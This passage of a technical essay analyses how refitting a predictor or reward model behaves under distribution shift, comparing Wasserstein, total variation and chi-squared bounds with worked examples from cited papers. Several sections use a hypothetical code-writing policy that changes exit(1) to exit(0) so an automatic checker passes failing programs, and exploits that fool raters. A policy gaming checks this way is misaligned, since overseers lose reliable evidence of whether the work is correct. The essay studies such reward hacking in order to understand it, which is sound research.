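The first term rewards a low risk score, and the second penalizes changing features. The maximum is at x' = x − εθ, so every applicant moves by the same vector. (θ stands for the weights on the features that applicants can change, which are three out of ten in the paper's simulation.) If the bank deploys θ' instead of θ, each applicant ends up ε‖θ − θ'‖ away from where they would be under θ. Matching each applicant with themselves is one plan for moving the probability, so W1 is at most ε‖θ − θ'‖. No plan can give a smaller average distance, because the means of the two distributions are that far apart.

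W1 suits this model because it uses Euclidean distance, as do the applicants' costs, so a higher-cost move also counts as larger in W1. On a finite data set, TV would normally be 1 after even a slight change of classifier, as with the shifted clouds in Li and Wai's experiment.

The second example is a family of normal distributions. The parameters θ consist of a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate, and the induced data have mean ε₁μ and standard deviation ε₂σ. The sensitivity in W1 is the larger of |ε₁| and |ε₂|. We can see why by generating the data sets for two values of θ from the same standard normal draws and matching the points that share a draw.

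No finite sensitivity in TV, KL or χ² covers this whole family. Two one-dimensional normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means 0.01 apart have a W1 of 0.01. If the standard deviation is 1, TV is 0.004, KL is 0.00005 and χ² is 0.0001. If the standard deviation is 0.001, TV is almost exactly 1, KL is 50 and χ² is about 10⁴³.

In both examples, the data points slide as θ changes. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, describe the general form, a location-scale family, in which θ shifts and stretches a fixed distribution by amounts linear in θ. They call such maps ubiquitous in the performative-prediction literature. One of their examples is an election forecast, where predicting a large margin discourages some voters, which changes the actual margin.

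W1 also works with finite samples. A continuous distribution gives probability zero to any finite set of points, so the TV distance between a sample and its source is 1 however large the sample is. The W1 distance between them shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Perdomo and colleagues use this to prove that refitting on samples brings the proxy close to the stable point if ε is below γ/(2β).

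That guarantee requires very large samples in high dimensions. To get within δ of the stable point, the theorem requires a sample size in each round that grows like (1/(εδ))^m, where m is the number of coordinates in a data point. With εδ = 0.1 and the 11 coordinates of the credit data, that is 10¹¹ points, ignoring constant factors. Numerical representations of text often have hundreds of coordinates.

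In some populations, individuals make large changes rather than small ones. For example, a driver who follows a navigation app's advice may switch to a road some distance away. W1 is still small if few people respond. For a single round, Rodemann and colleagues bound it by the share of data points that changed times the diameter of the space. In their German employment records, 1,816 of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs changed at least one recorded feature within 14 days, so W1 is at most about 0.03 times the diameter. They define the number of changed points through TV, so this is the earlier inequality W1 ≤ diameter · TV, and the bound does not depend on how much those people's features changed.

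### A one-character exploit

A policy that writes code can also jump, and the jump may be very short. Suppose an automatic checker runs each program and treats an exit code of 0 as a pass. An honest program of 1,000 characters calls exit(1) if its own tests fail. A second program is identical except that it calls exit(0) instead, so the checker passes it whether or not its tests fail. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Here it is 1, and dividing by the length gives a normalised edit distance of 0.001.

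If the old policy always writes the honest program and the new policy always writes the exploit, the policy's behaviour has changed completely, but W1 is 0.001. TV is 1, and KL and χ² are infinite.

If the gradient of the loss differs by a vector of length 1 between the two programs, the Lipschitz condition requires β to be at least 1,000, so β·W1 is at least 1. The true gradient shift is exactly 1, so the bound is valid, but the small W1 does not make the bound small because the large β offsets it.

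TV gives the same conclusion about refitting as W1. If the change of proxy that caused the switch had size 0.1, the W1 sensitivity is at least 0.01, and εβ/γ is at least 10/γ. The TV sensitivity is at least 10. Two gradients that differ by 1 cannot both be shorter than ½, so M is at least ½ and 2Mε/γ is also at least 10/γ. With γ = 1, both quantities are at least ten times the threshold.

An engineer who estimated β from ordinary programs could set it far too low. If a one-character change in those programs never moves the gradient by more than 0.001, β appears to be 1. The estimated bound on the gradient shift is then 0.001, a thousand times too low.

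The same is true in the two-group example, where exploits lie at distance R from everything else and W1 is 0.01R. If one component of the gradient is H on exploits and zero elsewhere, β must be at least H/R, so β·W1 is at least 0.01H for every R. Reducing R therefore lowers W1 without making the shift any safer.

Data for refitting usually include a label as well as a text, and the ground distance can count both. If raters recognise the exploit, they label the two programs differently. A ground distance that adds 1 when the labels differ then puts the programs 1.001 apart, so a β of about 1 is enough for this pair. The label doesn't help if the exploit fools the raters, because the exploit then gets the same label as the honest program and stays 0.001 away.

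### Edit distance, embeddings and the 0/1 distance

The next table repeats the calculation with other ground distances. In the table, e is the distance between the two programs' embeddings. An embedding is a vector that a neural network computes from a text, usually so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The 0/1 distance is 1 between any two different outputs.

| Ground distance | W1 | Smallest β that this pair allows | β·W1 |
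|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance divided by length | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Edit distance in characters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Embedding distance | e | 1/e | 1 |
| 0/1 distance | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The product is the same in every row because the example contains only one pair of programs. In practice, a single β has to cover all pairs, so the choice of ground distance matters a great deal.

For example, suppose the gradient differs by at most 1 between any two programs, and the policy rewrites the comments in its honest program. This changes 200 of the 1,000 characters but not what the program does, so the true gradient shift could be close to zero. Under normalised edit distance, W1 is 0.2, and with β = 1,000 the bound on the shift is 200. Under the 0/1 distance, the bound is 1. Once β is large enough to allow for the one-character exploit, edit distance gives a much worse bound than TV.

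Capping the bound doesn't fix the problem with edit distance. Since the gradient can't change by more than 1, one could set β = 1 and use the smaller of 1 and 1,000 times the normalised edit distance as the ground distance. But any two different programs of this length have a normalised edit distance of at least 0.001, so the capped distance between them is always 1 and W1 equals TV.

Under the 0/1 distance, where W1 equals TV, β is the largest difference between the gradients at any two outputs. This difference is at most 2M, so the W1 bound on the gradient shift implies the TV bound of 2M·TV. But under the 0/1 distance, a corrected typo counts as much as an exploit.

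Embeddings are an attempt at a better distance between outputs. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea for the penalty that keeps a policy near its reference version. Its example is a question about a picture of a small cat. The reference policy mostly answers "cat", one trained policy mostly answers "kitten", and another mostly answers "table". KL is infinite in both comparisons with the reference because the supports differ. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of KL, is the same in both. A Wasserstein distance with a semantic ground distance is smaller for the "kitten" policy, because "kitten" is closer in meaning to "cat" than "table" is.

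Na and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an approximate Wasserstein distance between next-token distributions. The user specifies the transport cost between each pair of tokens. They report better results than with KL and several other divergences, including higher win rates in dialogue generation with the small model Gemma-2B. These comparisons measure answer quality and don't test whether refitting is stable.

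Similarity of meaning is a poor guide to some exploits. A semantic distance would probably put the digits 0 and 1 close together, and would then treat the change from exit(1) to exit(0) as small.

The proof itself leaves the choice of cost wide open. A cost that someone has written down token by token may not even satisfy the triangle inequality, but the bound on the gradient shift still holds. Let g be a component of the gradient that changes by at most β·d(x, y) between any outputs x and y. Then every plan J for moving the probability satisfies

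$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P\, g - \mathbb{E}_Q\, g\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_J\,|g(X)-g(Y)| \;\le\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_J\, d(X,Y)$$

and the cheapest plan gives β·W1.

The reward model's features provide another ground distance. As in the previous section, suppose the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, with weights θ, and every feature vector has length 1. Let Δ be the features of the response that the rater preferred minus those of the other response. The gradient of the usual preference loss is −Δ/(1 + exp(θ·Δ)). If the distance between two data points is the distance between their Δ vectors, then β is at most 1 + ‖θ‖/2. This bound holds for all responses, including those nobody has produced, so limiting ‖θ‖ is enough to bound β.

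However, this distance is zero between two programs with identical features. The refitted reward model also gives them the same score, so replacing one with the other leaves the fit unchanged as long as the raters' preferences stay the same. The loop could therefore converge while the policy writes only the exploit.

### An oscillation that W1 barely registers

Proposition 1 of Mofakhami et al. shows that W1 cannot simply replace χ² in their convergence theorem for neural networks. The construction works for any positive ε, and the version below uses ε = 0.01.

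Let s = tanh θ + 2, which lies between 1 and 3. The proxy predicts f(x) = 100·s·x for inputs x between 0 and 0.03, and deploying it puts all the data at x = 0.01·s. Apart from terms that don't depend on the prediction, the loss is γ(f²/2 − 15f/4). The loss is strongly convex in the prediction and has its minimum at f = 3.75. Refitting therefore sets the slope so that the prediction at the current data point is 3.75.

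1. A proxy with slope 150 (s = 1.5) puts the data at 0.015.
2. Refitting needs a prediction of 3.75 at 0.015, so the new slope is 250 (s = 2.5), and the data move to 0.025.
3. Refitting needs a prediction of 3.75 at 0.025, so the slope returns to 150, and the data move back to 0.015.

The loop repeats these steps forever, and each refit turns s into 3.75/s. The stable point is s = √3.75, or about 1.94, but a loop that starts at any other s above 1.25 alternates between two values and never converges.

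W1 between the two data sets is 0.01. Mofakhami and colleagues measure the distance between two proxies by the root-mean-square difference in their predictions when x is uniform on the interval, which is √3 here, or about 1.73. The ratio of W1 to this distance is 0.0058, well within a W1 sensitivity of 0.01. Their theorem requires a certain quantity to be below 1. If W1 sensitivity could replace χ² sensitivity, that quantity would be about 0.91, and a smaller ε would bring it arbitrarily close to zero. But the two data sets have no point in common, so TV is 1, χ² is infinite, and the loop fails the χ² condition.

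The original theorem of Perdomo and colleagues does not cover this loop either, because it also requires a bound on β. With s as the parameter, the gradient of the loss at s = 1.5 is zero when the data are at 0.025 and −2.25γ when they are at 0.015. Moving the data by 0.01 therefore changes the gradient by 2.25γ, so β is at least 225γ. Over all the points that some proxy can induce, β is 1,425γ. The sensitivity in s is 0.01 and the curvature is at least γ, so the theorem's ratio is 14.25, but the theorem requires it to be below 1.

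Making ε smaller leaves the ratio at 14.25. With ε = 0.0001, the data would move by only 0.0001, but the slopes would be 15,000 and 25,000, and β would be 142,500γ. Changing ε in this construction is equivalent to changing the units of x. Measured in multiples of ε, the data always alternate between 1.5 and 2.5, and W1 is always 1.

The conditions of Mofakhami and colleagues limit how steeply the loss changes with the prediction, but not how steeply the prediction changes with x. Limiting the latter as well would exclude this example for small ε, but would not be enough to prove convergence under W1. The proof would also need the difference between two proxies to vary slowly with x whenever that difference is small on average. A reward model whose score jumps at a single character is similarly steep, and W1 sensitivity alone would not reveal this.

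### When a small W1 is informative

For the purpose of the convergence proof, the ideal ground distance between two outputs is the largest difference between their gradients:

$$d^*(x,y) = \sup_{\theta}\,\lVert \nabla \ell(x;\theta) - \nabla \ell(y;\theta)\rVert$$

With this choice, β is 1 and W1 bounds the gradient shift directly. Any other ground distance d is useful to the extent that β·d(x, y) is close to d*(x, y) for the outputs between which probability moves. For the loss ½‖z − θ‖², whose gradient is θ − z, Euclidean distance matches d* exactly. Normalised edit distance matches d* for the one-character exploit but is much larger than d* for the rewritten comments.

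When the distance between outputs suits the loss, W1 can be large for a move to unseen outputs that barely changes TV. Gibbs and Su cite an example in which all the probability starts at 0 and a share 1/n of it then moves to the point n. At n = 1,000, TV is only 0.001, but W1 is 1. The mean also moves by 1, so with the loss ½‖z − θ‖², the gradient and the refitted θ both shift by 1, the same amount as W1.

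Developers can test a ground distance on known exploits. For each exploit, they can find the nearest ordinary output and divide the difference between the two gradients by the ground distance between the two outputs. If these ratios are similar to those for pairs of ordinary outputs, a small W1 is some evidence that exploits of that kind will not move the refit far, but it is no evidence if the ratios are a thousand times larger, as in the program example. The test can only raise the estimate of β, and a new kind of exploit may raise it again.

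## Total variation and shifts of small probability

W1 is only as useful as its ground distance. Total variation needs no ground distance and stays finite when a policy produces new outputs, but it does not account for what kind of outputs gain probability.

### A limit on the probability of every event

TV is the largest change in the probability of any event, so it limits the change in the probability that an output is an exploit, even if nobody can yet say which outputs are exploits. In the two-group example, a TV of 0.01 is enough to show that the exploit rate rose by at most one percentage point. If the TV sensitivity is ε, changing the proxy by r changes the exploit rate by at most εr. W1 gives no such limit, since the one-character exploit went from never to always at a W1 of 0.001.

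TV suits populations in which few people respond, even if those few change drastically. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2024) considers developers who model how people will react to a predictor. If the model is right about everyone except a share p of the population, the TV distance between the modelled and true data distributions is at most p, whatever those people do.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a lending example. A bank lends to applicants whose credit score, between 0 and 1, is above a threshold, and receiving a loan changes an applicant's probability of repaying by, say, 0.2. Moving the threshold affects only the applicants whose decision flips. If the density of scores is never above 2, moving the threshold by 0.01 flips at most 2% of decisions and changes the data distribution by at most 0.004 in TV, so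 the sensitivity is at most 0.4.

TV can bound the change in expected loss as well as the gradient shift. If the loss lies between −B and B, its expected value changes by at most 2B·TV. Lin and Zrnic therefore pair TV with a bounded loss and W1 with a loss that is Lipschitz in the data, and note that the better choice depends on the problem.

### Gradient descent with a bounded loss

Li and Wai use the same two pairings to study losses that need not be convex, such as those of neural networks. In their loop, the developers deploy a proxy, draw a data point from the distribution it induces, take one gradient step and deploy the result:

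$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(z_t;\theta_t), \qquad z_t \sim D(\theta_t)$$

Here η is the step size. A non-convex loss can have several minimisers, so "the refitted proxy" is no longer well defined. Li and Wai therefore aim for something weaker than a stable point. Let g(θ) be the expected gradient at θ on the data that θ induces. They call θ a δ-stationary stable solution if ‖g(θ)‖² ≤ δ. When δ is 0 and the loss is strongly convex, such a θ is a stable point in the earlier sense.

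The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded below, that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in θ, and that the sampling noise in the gradient has limited variance, here σ₀² for simplicity. It also needs one of two pairs of conditions:

- the W1 sensitivity is ε, and the loss changes by at most C per unit of distance between data points;
- the TV sensitivity is ε, and the loss lies between −ℓ_max and ℓ_max, in which case C stands for 2ℓ_max.

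Under either pair, replacing the data from D(θ) with data from D(θ') changes the expected loss of any fixed proxy by at most Cε‖θ − θ'‖. Apart from noise, each gradient step lowers the expected loss on the current data by an amount proportional to ‖g‖². Deploying the new proxy then changes the data, which can raise the loss again, but by no more than Cε times the length of the step. The loss cannot fall forever, so ‖g‖² must eventually be small on average. With η = 1/√T, a proxy picked at random from the first T steps satisfies

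$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(\theta)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\text{constant}}{\sqrt{T}} \;+\; 4C\varepsilon\,(\sigma_0 + C\varepsilon)$$

The first term vanishes as training continues, but the second remains. Larger batches shrink it by reducing σ₀, and deploying only once every K steps also shrinks it. If the gradient is also bounded, the remainder approaches 16(Cε)² as K grows, regardless of the noise.

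Unlike the theorem for refitting, this one does not require ε to stay below a threshold. Li and Wai explain that the theorem requires the loss to be bounded or Lipschitz in the data, which strongly convex losses may not be. It therefore does not cover the squared-error loop that diverges through 1, 2, 3 and so on.

In practice, ε must still be below a threshold for the theorem to be informative, because a bounded loss with a β-Lipschitz gradient satisfies ‖g‖² ≤ 4βℓ_max at every proxy, trained or not. Even without noise, the remainder under TV is 16ℓ_max²ε², which exceeds this automatic limit when ε is above ½√(β/ℓ_max). If β and ℓ_max are both 1, the theorem is uninformative for ε above 0.5. At ε = 0.1, the smallest value compatible with the two-group example, it limits ‖g‖² to 0.16 without noise and to 0.96 with σ₀ = 1, compared with the automatic limit of 4.

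A small gradient doesn't guarantee that a stable point is near. The sigmoid loss, which Li and Wai give as an example of a bounded loss, is almost flat for proxies with extreme scores, so ‖g‖ can be tiny far from any stable point.

### Experiments on shifted points

Li and Wai thank an anonymous reviewer for pointing out that the analysis could extend to TV. Their experiments don't test that extension.

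The synthetic experiment has 800 data points with ten features each and labels from a linear rule, with 10% of the labels flipped. Deploying θ moves every point's features by −ε_L·θ and leaves its label unchanged. Li and Wai tried shift strengths ε_L of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 2, with ten runs of a million steps. The squared gradient fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher level for stronger shifts, as the theorem predicts. Accuracy stayed about the same at every strength, despite the larger remaining gradient under stronger shifts.

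The TV distance between two such sets of shifted points is generally 1, however close the proxies are, so the map has no finite TV sensitivity. Li and Wai claim only that this experiment meets the W1 conditions, with ε equal to the shift strength. If every step had drawn a fresh point from the underlying uniform distribution instead of reusing the same 800, the old and new populations would overlap and the TV sensitivity would be finite.

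In their other experiment, Li and Wai train a neural network to detect spam in a set of 4,601 emails. This experiment also shifts a fixed set of points, and its cross-entropy loss is unbounded, so neither half of the TV condition holds. The final gradient hardly depended on the strength of the shift, which they tentatively attribute to their model of the shift.

### Prediction sets at a stable point

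Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single prediction. Developers score how badly the predictor misses on each held-out example and find a cutoff that about 90% of the scores fall below. For a new case, they report every answer whose score is within the cutoff. The set contains the true answer at least 90% of the time if the new case comes from the same distribution as the held-out examples.

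Deployment can change that distribution, so Mahrous and Di Pietro ask when 90% coverage is possible at a stable point. They assume TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L·d(f, g), where d is a distance between predictors and L is the TV sensitivity. They prefer TV because it limits the change in the probability of every event, including the event that the set contains the true answer. Suppose a predictor is within r of the stable one, and its developers calibrate it on fresh data from its own deployment. Its coverage at the stable point is then at least 90% minus Lr, or 89% for L = 0.5 and r = 0.02. By the same argument, an exploit rate measured at the current proxy differs from the rate at the stable point by at most Lr.

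When L is 1 or more, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method can guarantee both coverage and informative sets in every environment. (The abstract says L > 1, but the theorem includes L = 1.) In their proof, the predictor assigns probability θ to a coin landing heads. The true probability is θ + a in one environment, capped at 1 − a, and θ − a in the other, with a minimum of a. Refitting drives the prediction up to 1 − a in the first and down to a in the second. If a is around 1/n, n observations cannot reliably distinguish the two environments, but the correct answer at the stable point is "heads" in the first and "tails" in the second. Any method must therefore risk a wrong answer or report both, which is uninformative.

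When L is below 1, a large enough sample overcomes the difficulty. Suppose the probability of heads is c + Lθ in one environment and c + δ + Lθ in the other. The two probabilities differ by only δ at every deployment, but the stable points differ by δ/(1 − L). To keep the shortfall in coverage below a fixed level, the sample size must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Compared with L = 0, that is about four times as much data at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9.

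A TV sensitivity below 1 ensures convergence for coins with squared error, where a TV of 0.1 moves the best prediction by 0.1, but it doesn't ensure convergence for all data. Suppose the loss is squared error and outcomes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean 0.3 + 1.25θ. TV is at most 0.4 times the difference between two means, so the TV sensitivity is about 0.5. But each refit multiplies the distance from the stable point by 1.25, so the loop diverges. The condition 2Mε/γ < 1 from the convergence proof doesn't apply here, because the gradient of squared error has no finite bound M.

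This example also contradicts a step in the paper's analysis of parametric predictors. Mahrous and Di Pietro cite a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues for a contraction factor of Lβ/γ, which would be 0.5 here, but Perdomo and colleagues measure sensitivity in W1. Similarly, when people alter their features, Mahrous and Di Pietro infer L from how far each person moves, which bounds W1, but TV could still be 1.

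Most of the paper's simulations use the normal model with mean 0.3 + Lθ, where L equals the W1 sensitivity and the TV sensitivity is about 0.4L. For L between 0 and 0.7, the sample size needed to bring the coverage shortfall below two percentage points was roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97, close to the predicted form. In a coin simulation, where L is the TV sensitivity, coverage stayed near 90% as L approached 1 only because the method reported both answers increasingly often.

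The paper also tests credit scoring with real applicant data and simulated manipulation. Prediction intervals calibrated on old data fell well below 90% coverage as manipulation increased. Retraining with fresh calibration kept coverage near 90% but produced wider intervals. In the normal and coin simulations, the same outcomes have positive probability before and after each deployment, so these simulations provide little evidence about strictly unseen outputs.

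### When 1% of the probability moves

Suppose ordinary outputs have a loss of 1, and 0.01 of the probability moves to paraphrases that also have a loss of 1. The expected loss doesn't change. If the same share moves to outputs with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss rises by 9.99. TV is 0.01 in both cases. With losses between 0 and 1,000, the TV bound on the change in expected loss is 10, which is nearly exact for the high-loss outputs and far too high for the paraphrases.

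With ℓ_max = 1,000 and β = 1, Li and Wai's theorem is also uninformative for the two-group example. The example has an ε of at least 0.1, and the theorem is uninformative for ε above 0.016.

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) makes the related objection that TV does not account for where two distributions differ. The paper gives an example in which TV falls while W1 rises.

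Some researchers who train language models think it is an advantage that TV measures how much probability moves, regardless of how rare the output was. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise PPO, a standard training algorithm that limits how far each sampled token's density ratio can move from 1. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO stops pushing it up, although less than 0.01 of the probability has moved. PPO may allow a common token's probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.80, because the ratio is still 0.81, although 0.19 of the probability has moved. Qi and colleagues limit TV or KL instead and report faster and more stable training. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) repeats the argument and adds that low-probability tokens are often exploratory.

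Like useful discoveries, exploits often start out rare, so a limit on probability ratios slows the growth of both. The guarantee Qi and colleagues prove multiplies total variation by the largest possible absolute reward, so it is also weak when a few outputs have extreme rewards.

Small shifts per token can also add up over a response. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 at each of 200 steps, the chance that a response contains it rises from 2% to 87%. The reward model scores whole responses, and the TV between the two response distributions is at least about 0.85.

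### When every output changes slightly

Suppose the policy starts opening every answer with "Sure." and changes nothing else. If it never did so before, TV is 1, so the TV bound allows any change in expected loss that the range of the loss permits. But if the reward model and the raters both ignore the opening word, refitting returns the same proxy.

One remedy is the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to describe shifts that combine small changes everywhere with large changes in a few places. The user picks a tolerance t, and the distance is the smallest share of the probability that has to move further than t. If the extra word is within the tolerance, it adds nothing to the distance, while a 0.01 share that moves to distant exploits still counts as 0.01. However, this distance again requires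 a ground distance, and under edit distance, any tolerance that covers the extra word also covers the change from exit(1) to exit(0).

Aolaritei and colleagues translate the shift in the data into a shift in the scores, because only the scores affect coverage. For refitting, the analogous step is to compare outputs by their loss gradients at the refitted proxy. Suppose the probability can be moved so that the gradient changes by at most t for all but a share ρ of it. If no gradient is longer than M, the gradient shift is at most t + 2Mρ. Adding "Sure." then adds almost nothing to the bound, while all of the one-character exploit's probability counts toward ρ if its gradient differs by more than t. However, developers can check this only after they have samples of the new outputs.

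### What a bounded loss repairs

Developers can bound the loss by design, for example by clipping it at 1 or using a sigmoid loss. The bound ℓ_max then holds for every output, including those nobody has produced, so the theorem doesn't depend on a constant estimated from past data. If a clipped loss lies between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.01 in TV changes its expected value by at most 0.01.

However, the bound applies only to the loss used in fitting. If each harmful output does 1,000 units of harm, clipping its loss at 1 doesn't reduce that harm. Expected harm still rises by about 10 when the share of these outputs rises by 0.01, and the loop may settle at a proxy whose policy keeps producing them.

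A bounded loss can also make refitting slower to correct an exploit. Suppose the reward model scores an exploit 10 points above an honest answer, but the rater prefers the honest one. With the usual preference loss, the gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of almost 1. With a sigmoid loss, the magnitude is about 0.000045, because the loss is nearly flat for confident mistakes. Li and Wai chose the sigmoid loss to make their classifier robust to outliers, but a rare exploit that the reward model scores far too high is also an outlier, so it has little effect on the refit.

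The contraction condition for refitting requires a bounded gradient rather than a bounded loss, so developers whose reward model uses fixed feature vectors of bounded length don't need to clip the usual preference loss.

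## Chi-squared divergence and the requirement of shared support

Neither the TV condition for refitting nor the original W1 theorem covers most reward models, because both require a loss that is strongly convex in the proxy's parameters. Mofakhami and colleagues prove a convergence theorem that does not require convexity in the parameters. Their theorem instead requires the distribution map to have limited sensitivity in chi-squared divergence, which is a much stronger assumption about the data.

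### Convexity in the predictions

A loss can be a simple function of the prediction even when the prediction is a complicated function of the parameters. Squared error, ½(f − y)², is a parabola in the prediction f, whatever network produced f. Mofakhami and colleagues therefore treat proxies as functions. Two networks with different weights but identical predictions count as the same proxy, and the data depend only on the predictions. They argue that none of the big applications gives reason to think a population responds to parameters.

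The distance between two proxies is the root-mean-square difference in their predictions over a base distribution, meaning the data before any deployment:

$$\lVert f - f'\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{base}}\,\lVert f(x)-f'(x)\rVert^2$$

The theorem makes four assumptions.

- For every pair of proxies, χ² between the data they induce is at most ε‖f − f'‖².
- For every pair of proxies, ‖f − f'‖² is at most C times the same average taken over the data that any deployed proxy induces. This is the norm-ratio condition.
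- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the prediction.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction is never longer than M.

Suppose also that the class of proxies is convex, so that any weighted average of two proxies in the class is in the class too. If G(f) is the proxy refitted on the data from f, then

$$\lVert G(f)-G(f')\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{\gamma}\,\lVert f-f'\rVert$$

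and refitting converges to a unique stable point when the factor is below 1.

The norm-ratio condition limits how much rarer a deployment can make the outputs on which proxies disagree. It holds if no output becomes more than C times rarer than in the base distribution. Suppose medical advice makes up 1% of the base data and 0.1% of a deployment's data. If two proxies differ only on medical advice, C must be at least 10. In the two-group example, with P as the base, C is about 1.01, because moving to Q makes ordinary outputs 1% rarer. If Q were the base and a policy moved to P, C would be 10,000.

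### Where χ² enters the proof

The proof has the same outline as the one for W1. At each data point, take the difference between the two refitted predictions and multiply it by the gradient of the loss. Call the product h. Strong convexity implies that γ times the mean squared difference in predictions is at most the change in the expectation of h when the data change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that change is at most √χ² times the root-mean-square of h, and h is never larger than M times the difference in predictions. With all averages taken over D(f), this gives

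$$\gamma\,\lVert G(f)-G(f')\rVert_{D(f)}^2 \;\le\; M\,\lVert G(f)-G(f')\rVert_{D(f)}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

One factor cancels, and C converts the remaining average over D(f) into an average over the base distribution.

The cancellation works because strong convexity and the χ² bound both involve a mean square. A TV bound would instead involve the largest difference at any single output, which can be large even when two networks are nearly identical on average. A W1 bound has a similar problem when predictions change steeply between neighbouring outputs, which is why the earlier counterexample oscillates forever.

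### What the theorem guarantees for networks

Networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class, because the average of two networks' predictions is usually a function that no single network of that size computes. The conference version of the paper by Mofakhami and colleagues summarised the theorem without conditions on the class. An erratum now refers readers to a corrected version with a separate guarantee for non-convex classes.

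The network guarantee covers only squared error and requires 2√(Cε)M/γ to be below 1. It also assumes that for every data distribution that arises, some network in the class comes within κ of the ideal prediction, which is the average label given the input. Refitting then approaches a neighbourhood of the stable point, with size proportional to κ. Large enough networks make κ as small as desired if the ideal predictions do not change too steeply. Each refit must also find the best network in the class, but gradient descent may stop at a worse one.

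Reward models are usually trained with a different loss, the preference loss, which depends on the difference between two responses' scores and flattens out as that difference grows. If the difference can reach S in either direction, M/γ is 1 + e^S. For S = 5, this is about 149, and the convex-class guarantee requires Cε to be below 0.000045. The network guarantee does not cover this loss.

### Shared support and a ceiling on χ²

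The sensitivity assumption applies to every pair of proxies in both orders, so all deployments must induce data with the same support. If a policy can produce an exploit under one proxy, it must give that exploit positive probability under every other proxy.

Even with shared support, the theorem leaves little room for χ² to grow. By strong convexity, the gradients at two predictions differ by at least γ times the gap between the predictions. Neither gradient is longer than M, so no two proxies can differ by more than 2M/γ on any output. The sensitivity assumption then gives

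$$\chi^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{2M}{\gamma}\right)^2 \;<\; 4$$

whenever √(Cε)M/γ is below 1, since C is at least 1. For the network guarantee, the ceiling is 1.

The shift in the two-group example has a χ² of 100, so it cannot occur in any loop the theorem covers, whichever proxies caused it. If exploits start at one in a million outputs, a χ² below 4 keeps their new share below about 0.2%, compared with 1% in the example.

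### Resample-if-Rejected

Mofakhami and colleagues give an example, called Resample-if-Rejected, of a population that meets their conditions. They have in mind users of a social network who reword a post after an automatic filter rejects it. The proxy's predictions f(x) lie between 0 and 1 − δ, for some fixed δ between 0 and 1. Each data point arises as follows.

1. Draw x from the base distribution.
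2. Reject it with probability f(x) + δ.
3. If it survives, keep it. Otherwise, replace it with a fresh draw from the base distribution, which faces no second check.

Let r be the average rejection probability. The density ratio of the resulting data to the base distribution at x is 1 − (f(x) + δ) + r, which lies between δ and 2 − δ. The ratio cannot exceed 2 because the final output is one of two draws from the base distribution. An output that the base distribution lacks can never appear. To make some outputs 10,000 times as likely by choosing among draws, a population would need at least 10,000 draws for each output it keeps.

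The constants follow from the density ratio. Switching between proxies f and f' changes the density at x by the base density times the difference between f(x) − f'(x) and its average. The induced density is at least δ times the base density, so squaring this change and dividing by the induced density gives a χ² of at most ‖f − f'‖²/δ. This makes ε equal to 1/δ, and C is also 1/δ. With squared error and labels of 0 and 1 − δ, γ is 1 and M is 1 − δ. The contraction factor is then (1 − δ)/δ, which is below 1 only if δ exceeds 0.5. For networks, the factor doubles and δ must exceed two-thirds.

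At δ = 0.5, every output is between 0.5 and 1.5 times as likely as in the base distribution. The convex-class guarantee therefore covers only responses milder than this, while the two-group example needs a change by a factor of 10,000. A larger δ makes the population less responsive. At δ = 0.9, every output has at least a 90% chance of rejection, and the proxy only determines where between 90% and 100% that chance falls.

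The population also replaces each rejected output with a random one, which could easily score worse on the proxy, whereas training moves a policy toward outputs that score better.

### The credit-scoring experiment

Mofakhami and colleagues tested the theorem on the credit data that Perdomo and colleagues also used. The proxy was a two-layer network with six hidden units. After a rejection, the simulation replaced only the features that applicants can easily change, such as the number of open credit lines, with those of another applicant chosen at random. They ran the experiment with four values of δ.

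| δ | Density ratio to the base | Convex-class factor | Network factor | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 9 | 18 | none |
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 1.5 | 3 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.43 | 0.86 | convergence |
| 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.22 | convergence |

They say the results fit their expectations, but the theory allows either convergence or divergence at 0.1 and 0.4, so only the runs at 0.7 and 0.9 could have contradicted it. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units also converged at those two values.

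At δ = 0.7, the theorem gives a final neighbourhood of about 45κ. The predictions only range from 0 to 0.3, so the guarantee is uninformative unless the network can match the ideal prediction to within about 0.007. At δ = 0.9, the neighbourhood is about 5κ.

The experiment may also break the shared-support condition. The proof for replacing only some features assumes that they are independent of the rest, which ensures that the replacement preserves the support. In real credit data, income and the number of open loans are probably related. Swapping loan counts between applicants would then create combinations that were rare or absent before, and the limits on the density ratio would no longer hold. Convergence despite this would be mild evidence that refitting can tolerate some new outputs.

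### Distances between proxies

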